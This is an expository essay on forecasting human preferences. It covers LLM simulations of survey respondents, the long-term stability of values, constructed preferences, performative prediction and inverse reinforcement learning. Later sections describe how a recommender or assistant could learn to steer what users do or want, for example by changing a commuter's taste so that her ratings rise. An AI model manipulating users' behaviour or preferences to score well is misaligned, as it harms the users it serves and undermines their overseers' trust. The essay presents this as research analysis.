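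Irrelevant information only partly explains poor simulations, because the personal records also contain useful information that the language model fails to extract. Ahn and colleagues gave the same records to ridge regression, a simple statistical method, trained to predict deviations. It explained 15.4% of the variance on the Twin-2K-500 questions, against 5.3% for the simulations, and 9.0% against 4.4% in the 19 new studies. However, the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict.

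Further training the language model also helps when the training data include answers to the target questions. Park and colleagues raised GSS accuracy to 75.2% by training a smaller model on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers from Twin-2K-500 and tested it on the new studies, the variation in its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it became worse at working out who held which opinion. The question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance to 1.7%.

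### When simulations can replace participants

Estimating what share of a population supports a policy requires only an accurate average. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested whether simulations can provide one. They did the work for Verasight, a polling firm with a commercial interest in human respondents. One simulation system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Simulations therefore seem most reliable on questions where polls already exist and researchers need simulations least.

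In the five experiments that Park and colleagues included, the simulations ranked the effects well by size but exaggerated them, typically by a factor of 4.9, even when given interviews and survey answers. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so someone who planned a study around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

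A safer method is to ask some real people and use simulations to make their answers go further. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether this would allow researchers to recruit fewer participants. In its simplest form, the method estimates a population average as:

λ × (average simulated answer) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer)

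Both averages are of simulated answers. The first comes from a large group of simulated people, and the second from simulations of people who have also given real answers. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the simulations get. If every simulated answer is ten points too high, the real answers correct the error. But the estimate becomes more precise only if the simulations also help predict who will answer above or below the average.

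An unlimited supply of simulated answers can reduce variance by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ (rho) is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. In an experiment, the researchers calculate ρ among people in the same condition to exclude the effect of the experiment. Doing without 10% of the participants requires a ρ of at least √0.1, or about 0.32. In 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, the median ρ was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. When Wang and colleagues removed 10% of the real answers from studies of the original size, the simulations didn't make up for the loss in any of the 500 attempts per experiment.

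One of these experiments tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. The simulations produced an average effect of 0.94 standard deviations, reasonably close to the human effect of 0.76. But ρ was 0.003, so the simulations gave almost no information about who in each group would answer above or below its average.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more favourable case, in which Democrats and Republicans guessed how the other party viewed them. The models were given each person's party, which bears directly on the answers. The best model had an average ρ of 0.22, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, even with a weight chosen using all the human data. Newer models came closer to the human averages but were not always better at distinguishing between individuals.

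An assistant that acts for one user cannot rely on averages. If it must decide whether to pay extra for the commuter to sit in a quiet carriage, her answer to that question last month is likely to be a much better guide than her politics and personality scores. If she has never answered it, the assistant can ask her, which takes less time than a two-hour interview.

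## How stable values are over years, and how well they predict conduct

The commuter's answer about the quiet carriage will probably still hold next month, but an assistant that plans years ahead also needs to estimate how long such answers last and whether she will act on them. Psychologists have studied both questions for values, in some cases following people for more than twenty years.

### How psychologists measure values

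Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* The theory lists ten values that people everywhere hold to different degrees: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for those close by), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, serve similar goals and values on opposite sides, such as security and stimulation, tend to conflict.

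In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Children and others who find abstract terms difficult can take a later questionnaire that describes fictitious people. One description begins "Being very successful is important to her", and the respondent rates on a six-point scale how similar this woman is to herself.

People tend to rate almost every value as important, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings. If someone rates security 6 and stimulation 5, and her average is 5.5, her scores are +0.5 and −0.5. This removes her general tendency to give high or low ratings and leaves her priorities.

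### The same people, years later

Values can be stable in two ways. People may keep their positions relative to one another, so that those who care most about security today still care most about it in ten years. Researchers measure this rank-order stability by correlating people's answers at the two times. The average importance people give a value may also stay the same, even if many of them change rank.

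*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys over twelve years. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,875 Australians twice. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) surveyed 270 young adults three times.

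| Study | Age at the start | Time between surveys | Average rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 20–28 | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| Lake and colleagues | 18–75 | 2 years | 0.55 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 16–84 | 1 year | 0.53 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 16–84 | 12 years | 0.44 |

The questionnaire seems to affect the measured stability of values at least as much as the number of years between surveys. In the Dutch study, the correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. People's values are unlikely to change that much in one year and then nearly stop changing, so most of the first-year drop is probably noise in the answers. The survey measured two of its nine values with a single question each. If all of the first-year drop is noise, the twelve-year stability of the values is about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83. But Leijen and colleagues included only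 people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the original panel, and those who dropped out may have changed more.

They also compared each person's own ranking of the nine values in 2008 and 2020 and found an average correlation of 0.61. This is higher than 0.44 partly because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings would agree to some extent.

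Young adults' values change most. Over the twelve years, rank-order stability was 0.34 among Millennials, who were 21 on average at the start, and 0.47 among baby boomers, who were 54. Average scores also moved more among the young. Millennials came to care more about security, universalism, self-direction and benevolence, and less about stimulation and power. In the fitted model, their score for stimulation fell by about half a point, compared with a gap of 0.85 points between them and the oldest generation in 2008.

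Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed two German panels, one covering 18 years and the other 26, and found that all values kept changing up to the age of 40. As people got older, they gave more weight to caring for others and to order and tradition, and less to success and status. Change may continue after 40, since Smallenbroek and Stanciu's *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which used the Dutch panel again, this time with 10,860 people, found that values change until late adulthood.

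A forecaster can't infer these changes from a single survey of people of different ages. *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, which compares people aged 18 to 75, finds that older people care less about hedonism. In the Dutch panel, younger generations were also more hedonistic than older ones, but no generation's hedonism changed over the twelve years. A difference between age groups in a single survey therefore need not mean that people lose interest in pleasure as they age.

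The values a person ranks highest are usually the most stable. Lake and colleagues estimated a separate two-year correlation around each level of importance. Near the 80th percentile, stability averaged 0.77, as high as for personality traits, while near the 20th it was only about 0.35. The difference was especially large for wealth, at 0.92 against 0.25. A person who cares a great deal about money will probably still do so in two years, but someone who ranks it low may move it up or down. Benevolence and security did not follow this pattern, possibly because social norms support them whatever a person's own priorities are.

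### Whether people foresee their own change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages underestimate how much their values will change. If they are right, a forecaster can't simply ask people what they will value in future. In one of their studies, 2,717 adults rated the importance of Schwartz's ten values. Some then answered again as they would have done ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared the change people predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered, for example 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds. Predicted change was smaller than remembered change at every age, though the gap was narrower among older people. They found the same pattern for personality and for favourites such as music, food and best friends.

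The study did not follow anyone over time, so people may have exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. To check this for personality, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American panel that had tested the same people about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52. In their own sample, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. This suggested that people remembered past change accurately but underestimated future change. But the panel had used a different questionnaire, as Jarrett (2013) objects in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, and a noisier questionnaire would make people seem to change more.

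The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone has an extraversion score of 50 and expects it to move by 15 points in the next ten years, but doesn't know in which direction. Her best single prediction is 50, halfway between 35 and 65, so she seems to expect no change even though she expects a change of 15 points. Similarly, if she thinks there is a 40% chance that her favourite band will change in ten years, her best guess is still that it will stay the same.

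Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, and the change they predicted was again smaller than the change they reported. This question avoids the problem of direction, but there is no record of actual change to compare the answers with.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students predicted their later answers about their personality and values, and afterwards recalled their earlier ones. Actual change was larger than predicted change by 0.72 standard deviations and larger than remembered change by 0.51. Both figures are probably too high, because noise in the answers counts as actual change.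 Noise affects predicted and remembered change less, because people predict or recall answers in the same sitting as they give their current ones. The gap between predicted and remembered change, which avoids this problem, was only 0.18.

The students mostly failed to predict declines in their own personality ratings. In the first group, those whose ratings fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points out of 100, but their ratings dropped by about 12. Those whose ratings rose by 13 points had predicted a rise of nearly 8.

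Two teams have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same American panel, which asked people to predict their life satisfaction about ten years ahead. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, report that satisfaction changed more than people had predicted. In their reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) found the same on average. People predicted a change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the actual change was 0.97. But only 36% of individuals had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. Younger people tended to expect too much improvement and the oldest too much decline.

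People do seem to underestimate how much personality changes in general. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents put personality traits among the most stable, but panel data on 166,971 people showed that average traits change about as much as life satisfaction, self-esteem or income. People probably do expect too little change in themselves, though by less than the 2013 study suggested, and their forecasts of their own values mostly reflect what they value now.

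### From values and intentions to acts

Values predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with how often they did common things that express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour, and hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately. Security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally related. Social pressure is a likely reason for the difference, since most people help their friends and obey rules whether or not they care deeply about doing so, but few go skydiving or keep a fast unless they want to.

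In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues describe the relation between values and behaviour as usually weak to moderate, but propose that it is stronger for values a person considers important. Lake and colleagues cite their earlier finding that, among people who cared a lot about tradition, its importance correlated at 0.66 with traditional behaviour two years later, compared with 0.20 among those who cared little. In most of these studies, people report both their values and their behaviour, so a wish to seem consistent may strengthen the correlations. The effect of importance is also not settled, because a study of 1,857 people in four countries, who rated a partner's behaviour as well as their own, found that importance made no difference to the strength of the relation.

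Intentions are more specific than values and predict behaviour better. The psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses in 2002 and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended to do and what they did, which means intentions explained 28% of the variation in behaviour. In the studies of health behaviour that Sheeran reviewed, inaction was easier to predict from intentions than action. More than nine in ten people who did not intend to act did nothing, but only about half of those who intended to act did so.

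A correlation can also overstate the effect of intentions, because people find it easy to intend what they already do. Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore analysed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour shifted by only 0.36. The research on routine found that past behaviour predicts familiar actions in stable settings better than intentions do.

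### Preferences made on the spot

These studies assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in 1971 with pairs of bets such as the following.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 to win $4 | 1/36 to lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 to win $16 | 25/36 to lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

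When choosing between a safe bet and a long shot, many people take the safe bet but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, 127 of 173 people asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was much rarer, so random error can't explain the result.

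Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but values it at $3.80 and the long shot at $6, and is willing to buy and sell at those prices. A trader could buy the safe bet from her for $3.80, sell her the long shot for $6, and then offer to trade the safe bet back for the long shot. She would accept, and would end up with her original bet and $2.20 less. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to show that the effect came from careless experiments, but in 1979 they found it again with real money and tighter controls.

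No reward function that gives each bet one number can explain both her choice and her prices, unless one of them is a mistake. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) found that most reversals happened because people priced the long shot too high. A price is an amount of money, so people naming one seem to concentrate on the amounts they could win and neglect the probabilities. If so, the woman may prefer the safe bet and be bad at pricing. But someone who trusts prices more than choices could argue that she prefers the long shot and chose badly, and the data on her bets alone would not show which view is right.

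Choice blindness raises doubts about the reasons people give. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. They often justified the choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

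The same group found similar results with moral opinions in 2012. They gave 160 participants a questionnaire in which a hidden strip of paper reversed the meaning of two statements after they had been rated. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer.

The experiments show that people can invent reasons for choices they never made, but they are weaker evidence that people had no preference to begin with. The faces belonged to strangers and the choice had no consequences, so people may have been nearly indifferent or may have forgotten which photograph they picked. These explanations are less convincing when people accept a reversed moral statement, though people may trust a form in their own handwriting more than their memory.

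Arbitrary numbers can also affect what people say they will pay. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then how much they would pay at most. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Nearly all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a cheaper trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, because people's prices made sense relative to one another but started from an arbitrary number.

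Later experiments have often found much smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises, and found an effect about half as large that was not statistically significant. Arbitrary numbers probably affect some prices, but the keyboard result is a poor guide to how large the effect is.

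### When preferences are firm

In 1991 Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies how to ask people about their values, described two extreme views. In the first, people already have an answer to any question a researcher might ask. In the second, they have firm answers only about matters they know well, and must work out the rest from a few basic values when asked. The second view fits the experiments better. Most people have often decided what to have for breakfast but have never priced a bet with an 11/36 chance of winning, so they have to work out a price.

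In 2003, List tested the effect of trading experience at a sports-card fair. He gave people one of two collectibles of similar value at random and offered to exchange it for the other, so about half should have wanted to swap. Ordinary visitors usually kept what they had, but dealers swapped nearly half the time. Experienced traders were therefore much less affected by which item they were given, although people who already knew their own tastes may also have been more likely to become dealers.

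In the panel studies, the values people care about most are also the most stable, which supports the same view for values. No one has yet shown that people whose values last for years also resist swapped answers and arbitrary prices. A firm value may also leave a particular choice open. The commuter could care about quiet all her life and still have no settled view on whether a quiet carriage is worth £2 or £5.

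### Predicting how a life turns out

Even with a perfect forecast of someone's values, we could not predict how her life will go. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict life outcomes from data on 4,242 American families, many with unmarried parents. The data followed each family from a child's birth to the age of nine and contained 12,942 variables, some of them from interviews with parents, teachers and the children. The teams also saw how half of the families were doing when the child was 15, and had to predict the outcomes for the others.

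The six outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, and whether the family suffered an eviction, the main carer lost a job or the main carer took part in job training. The organisers scored each set of predictions by:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These were only slightly better than the scores of the organisers' simple comparison model, which used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

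Grit is the outcome most like a value, whereas evictions and job losses depend largely on landlords, employers and luck. Grit was among the hardest outcomes to predict, perhaps because nobody had asked the children about it before. The teams had to infer it from other facts, much as a simulation has to infer an answer from a person's other answers.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They divide the error into two parts. The first comes from information missing from the data, such as events after the child turned nine, circumstances no question had covered, and details that crude answers left out. This part sets the prediction ceiling. The second part, learning error, arises because a few thousand families are too few to show how thousands of variables combine. More families would reduce learning error, so the ceiling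 may be higher than 0.2, the best score so far.

### Forecasting a value twelve years ahead

The Dutch correlations show roughly how well a forecaster can predict someone's values from one old questionnaire. Suppose a baby boomer and a Millennial each scored one standard deviation above their generation's average for self-direction in 2008. The best forecast for each in 2020 is the correlation multiplied by that one standard deviation, which puts the baby boomer 0.57 standard deviations above average and the Millennial 0.27. Knowing the old score reduces the typical error by about 18% for the baby boomer, but only 4% for the Millennial. Asking several questions about each value, or asking more than once, would improve both forecasts by reducing noise, but would not make up for real change in the Millennial's values.

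A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about the top values of someone over 40, perhaps for a decade, and about the general direction in which a large group of young adults will change. What one 20-year-old says about their values, or what anyone says about the values they rank low, may be a poor guide within a few years. Some questions may be new to a person, such as how much she would pay to sit in a train's quiet carriage. An assistant should ask these close to the time of the decision and in more than one way. If she names £5 as the price she would pay but turns down a seat offered at £3, she probably has no settled preference yet.

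## What happens when people learn of the prediction

Even a good forecast of someone's choice can fail if they hear about it. In the choice competitions and survey simulations, nobody saw the forecast before answering. Elsewhere, people often see forecasts, such as published polls, or are affected by them, as when a video site uses them to select what to show. The forecast can then change what people do, which may make it wrong or make it come true. A system that makes many forecasts may therefore improve its accuracy more by changing people's behaviour than by modelling it better.

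### Someone who does the opposite

Suppose the commuter on the 7:42 learns that someone is predicting which train she will take, and decides to prove the predictor wrong. The philosopher Michael Scriven calls such people contrapredictive in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). They value proving the predictor wrong more than the difference in value between their best and worst options. If her best train is worth 3 to her and her worst is worth 1, she is contrapredictive when proving the predictor wrong is worth more than 2.

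She could toss a coin, but with two trains the predictor would still be right half the time. Scriven's better strategy is for her to work out the prediction herself and then do something else, which defeats even a secret prediction. If she knows everything the predictor knows about her and can draw the same conclusions, she will avoid whichever train that information points to. So the information must point either to the wrong train or to none. Scriven thought her choice could still have a cause. A scientist might explain afterwards exactly why she took the 7:55, although nobody could have predicted it. He thought the same would be true of a computer programmed to behave this way.

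A person who wants to defy a predictor can work out his prediction and do something else. If he foresees this and reverses the prediction, she can work out the reversal too. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), replied that this argument tacitly assumes both have enough time to compute. His failure shows that she is unpredictable in principle only if he had time to finish his calculation, and she can be sure of defeating him only if she had time to finish hers. But each must reproduce the other's reasoning. Suppose this takes one second longer than the other person's reasoning took. If she thinks for 10 seconds, he needs 11, but then she needs 12, and so on, so they can never both have enough time.

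Lewis and Richardson see no reason to assume that such a pair exists. Without that assumption, Scriven can show that for any predictor there could be a chooser with enough time to escape it, but not that some chooser could escape every predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't solve the problem, because a predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever finish.

In practice, a commuter cannot reproduce in her head what a program has calculated from millions of journeys. But she may not need to, because predictors often reveal their predictions by acting on them. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a bad record, and the driver, seeing that the agent expects another accident, takes more care. Scriven therefore advises a predictor with secret information to save it until a lot is at stake.

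### Predictions a person could accept

Most people have no wish to defy a prediction, but Donald MacKay, who worked on computing and the brain, argued that even a cooperative person need not accept a prediction of her own choice. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist who can see the complete state of her brain, calculates what she is about to decide, and writes it down. If she reads the note and believes it, her brain contains a belief that wasn't there when the scientist made the calculation, so his description of her brain is out of date. She would therefore be wrong to believe the prediction, even though the scientist was right to believe it as long as he kept it to himself.

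MacKay accepted that the scientist could allow for the effect of the note on, say, her breathing, but he thought this impossible for the part of her brain that takes in the note. The main reply is that it is possible there too. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, argues that if the brain obeys deterministic laws, so does its response to a message, and a powerful enough calculation could find a prediction that stays true after she has read it. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, gives an everyday example. If a scientist told him he would have a full English breakfast without beans, he would believe it and still leave out the beans.

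MacKay replied that she would be right to believe such a prediction, but would not be wrong to disbelieve it, since her disbelief would make it false. The philosopher William Hasker then proposed a prediction that also says she will believe it. She will not disbelieve this prediction if the scientist has calculated correctly, even if disbelieving it would involve no contradiction. Coghill regards a similar case as a strong counterexample, because MacKay's idea of freedom requires her to be able to prove the prediction wrong.

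MacKay's argument still gives forecasters a reason to say whether a prediction assumes that the person will hear it. "She will take the 7:42 if nobody tells her" can be true for everyone, including her. She still does not know what she will choose while she is making up her mind, and Fink thinks this ignorance makes her options feel open.

### A published forecast that comes true

A prediction that allows for its own effect is easier to find for a large group than for one brain. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the result with a response function R, which gives the outcome that follows each published forecast:

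outcome = R(forecast)

A forecast comes true if the outcome it produces equals the forecast itself. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters lose interest when she seems safe. If a pollster publishes a forecast, her share is 70 − 0.25 × forecast. If he publishes his private estimate of 60%, she gets 70 − 15 = 55%. To find a forecast that comes true, he has to solve x = 70 − 0.25x, which gives x = 56. If he publishes 56%, she gets 70 − 14 = 56%, even though everyone has read the forecast.

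The formula need not be a straight line. If the forecast is 0%, the vote can't be lower than the forecast, and if it is 100%, the vote can't be higher. So if the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the vote jump, at least one forecast must equal the vote it produces. Votes come in whole numbers, so a real response is never perfectly continuous, but in a large electorate the steps are too small to matter.

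Larger jumps do matter. Scriven objected that a large jump is likely at 50%, where the forecast switches from one winner to the other. Some people may want a candidate to do well without wanting her to win. Suppose she gets 45% of the vote if the forecast puts her ahead and 55% if it doesn't. Then no forecast comes true, and the pollster can't even name the right winner. If being forecast to win lost her only three percentage points, a forecast of 52% would come true.

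The contrary commuter is an extreme case of the same problem, since she takes whichever train the forecaster doesn't predict. The forecaster might instead give a probability that she takes the 7:42. Scriven answers that she can defeat this too, for example by taking it 30% of the time when the forecast is 70%. But that rule is continuous, and a forecast of 50% would be correct. To defeat every forecast, she needs a rule with a jump, such as always taking the 7:42 if the forecast is 50% or lower and never taking it if the forecast is higher.

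A forecaster can still be right on average by randomising. Across many elections like the one with the ten-point jump, a pollster could publish 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The candidate would get 55% after the first forecast and 45% after the second, so forecasts and votes would both average about 50%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find randomised predictions that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. But each forecast in this example would miss by about five points, so it would be little use for predicting the winner.

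A correct forecast may be hard to find even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how people would respond to every possible forecast, including how far they would believe it. Economists have also disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that when a public prediction defeats itself, at least one other would usually be correct.

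The effect of a public forecast also depends on whether people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera calls people hermits if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and trackers if they do the same, like depositors in a bank run. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even if the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome privately. If a trusted forecaster says that all depositors will withdraw their money, this may cause a run, and saying that nobody will may prevent one. Either forecast would then be correct, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the second.

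### When retraining settles down

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. Here a model makes a prediction for each person, rather than one forecast for a whole electorate, and using the model changes the data that developers collect next. Developers usually handle changing data by retraining the model on the latest batch.

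To see when this works, suppose the same election is repeated and the pollster always publishes the previous result as the new forecast. In the table, the weak response is the one above, 70 − 0.25 × forecast, and the strong response is 126 − 1.25 × forecast. A forecast of 56% comes true under both.

| Election | Forecast, weak response | Vote | Forecast, strong response | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
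| 1 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 51 |
| 2 | 55 | 56.25 | 51 | 62.25 |
| 3 | 56.25 | 55.94 | 62.25 | 48.19 |

With the weak response, each revision cuts the forecast's distance from 56 to a quarter of what it was. With the strong response, each revision increases that distance by a quarter, so the pollster keeps moving away from 56, a forecast they could have published at the start.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out. Under certain assumptions about how the error is measured, repeated retraining converges on a single model if:

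ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε (epsilon) measures how much the data shift when the model changes. γ and β describe the error measure and are unrelated to the γ and β in theories of choice. A larger γ means the error rises more steeply around the best model, and a larger β means the best model depends more on the data. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the outcome must move by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast.

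The basic theory also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should keep responding to the effects of their models instead of searching for an equilibrium. That advice makes most sense where people learn from earlier forecasts or stop trusting them, because the equilibrium then moves.

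### Learning what people do or steering them

When retraining settles, it ends at what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable model, one that fits the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would. This model can be very different from the performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use produces.

Suppose a video site predicts how likely a viewer is to watch a cookery video. The higher the prediction, the more prominently the site displays the video, so she watches with exactly the predicted probability. If the site predicts 50%, she watches half of these videos. The model is perfectly calibrated because its predictions match how often she watches, and it is stable because retraining on the new data changes nothing. Yet its average squared error is 0.25, the largest any prediction could have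 in this example. Perdomo proves that this can happen in general, so a forecaster can pass every test of calibration and still have chosen the worst prediction available.

If the site predicted 100%, she would watch every cookery video and the error would be zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model into two parts, which they call learning and steering:

error in use = error on present data + (error on the data it produces − error on present data)

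For the switch from 50% to 100%, this is 0 = 0.5 + (0 − 0.5). A prediction of 100% describes her present behaviour worse than 50% does, with an error of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Its error falls to 0 only because the prediction changes her behaviour. Predicting 0% would also give an error of 0, because she would then never watch the videos, whether or not she would have enjoyed them.

Ordinary retraining only fits the latest data, so it does not search for such moves. But a system that learns from its own results over months, and scores well whenever its predictions come true, could discover them even if no developer intended it to. How much it could gain depends on its performative power, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's term for how much a platform can steer people through its predictions. A site that supplies most of what someone watches presumably has more of this power than one they visit once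 a month.

### Systems that change what people want

The viewer may simply have watched whatever was at the top of the page, without any change in her tastes. If a system does change her tastes, even her sincere satisfaction becomes hard to interpret. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a person whose reward function can change over time and can be influenced by an AI system. The same event can then score differently under the person's earlier and later reward functions. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

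Suppose an assistant plans ten journeys for the commuter to maximise her total satisfaction. It could find her a fairly quiet seat each time, which she rates 6, or put her in crowded carriages and encourage her to enjoy the company. She rates the crowded carriages 2 at first, but after two journeys her taste changes and she rates them 9. Which plan scores higher depends on whether the assistant uses her original ratings throughout or her rating at the time of each journey.

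| Wants used to score all ten journeys | Quiet seats | Changing her taste |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 60 | 20 |
| Those she has at the time of each journey | 60 | 76 |
| Those she has at the end | 60 | 90 |

An assistant that maximises the ratings she gives at the time will change her taste. It can do this without misleading her about anything, because she really does enjoy the later journeys.

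Scoring the assistant by her original wants removes this incentive, but it would also tie the assistant to those wants if she changed for reasons of her own, as many young adults do over a decade. Scoring could instead use the wants she would have developed without the assistant, but nobody can observe those. Forbidding anything that might change her wants would leave the assistant with little to do, since even suggesting a new route could give her a taste for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment for this setting and concludes that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. The argument is about a system's incentives, so measuring how much real systems change people's wants requires experiments.

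One such experiment would give the assistant to a random half of a group of commuters and later ask everyone to rate the same crowded carriage. If those with the assistant rated it 9 and the others still rated it 2, the assistant would have changed what its users want. Their ratings would not show whether this change was good for them, because they would be judging by the tastes the assistant gave them.

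## Inferring what people want from what they do

A person's wants are harder to observe than her actions, even when nobody has interfered with her tastes. Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard way of inferring wants from actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse method, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. To do this, a program has to assume a planner, which is a rule for how rewards lead to choices. It usually assumes the softmax rule and looks for the rewards that would have made the observed choices most probable. If a driver regularly takes a road that is four minutes longer but avoids a steep hill, the program infers that avoiding the hill is worth more to her than four minutes.

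In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Economists use much the same mathematics to predict how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past behaviour contains little evidence of what Danes would do under a low tax. By estimating what car owners want, economists calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

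These results depend on the assumed planner. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without assuming one.

### One policy, many explanations

They write p(R) = π when a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, and the pair (p, R) then explains the person's behaviour. They suppose that the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. Their theorem is:

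for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

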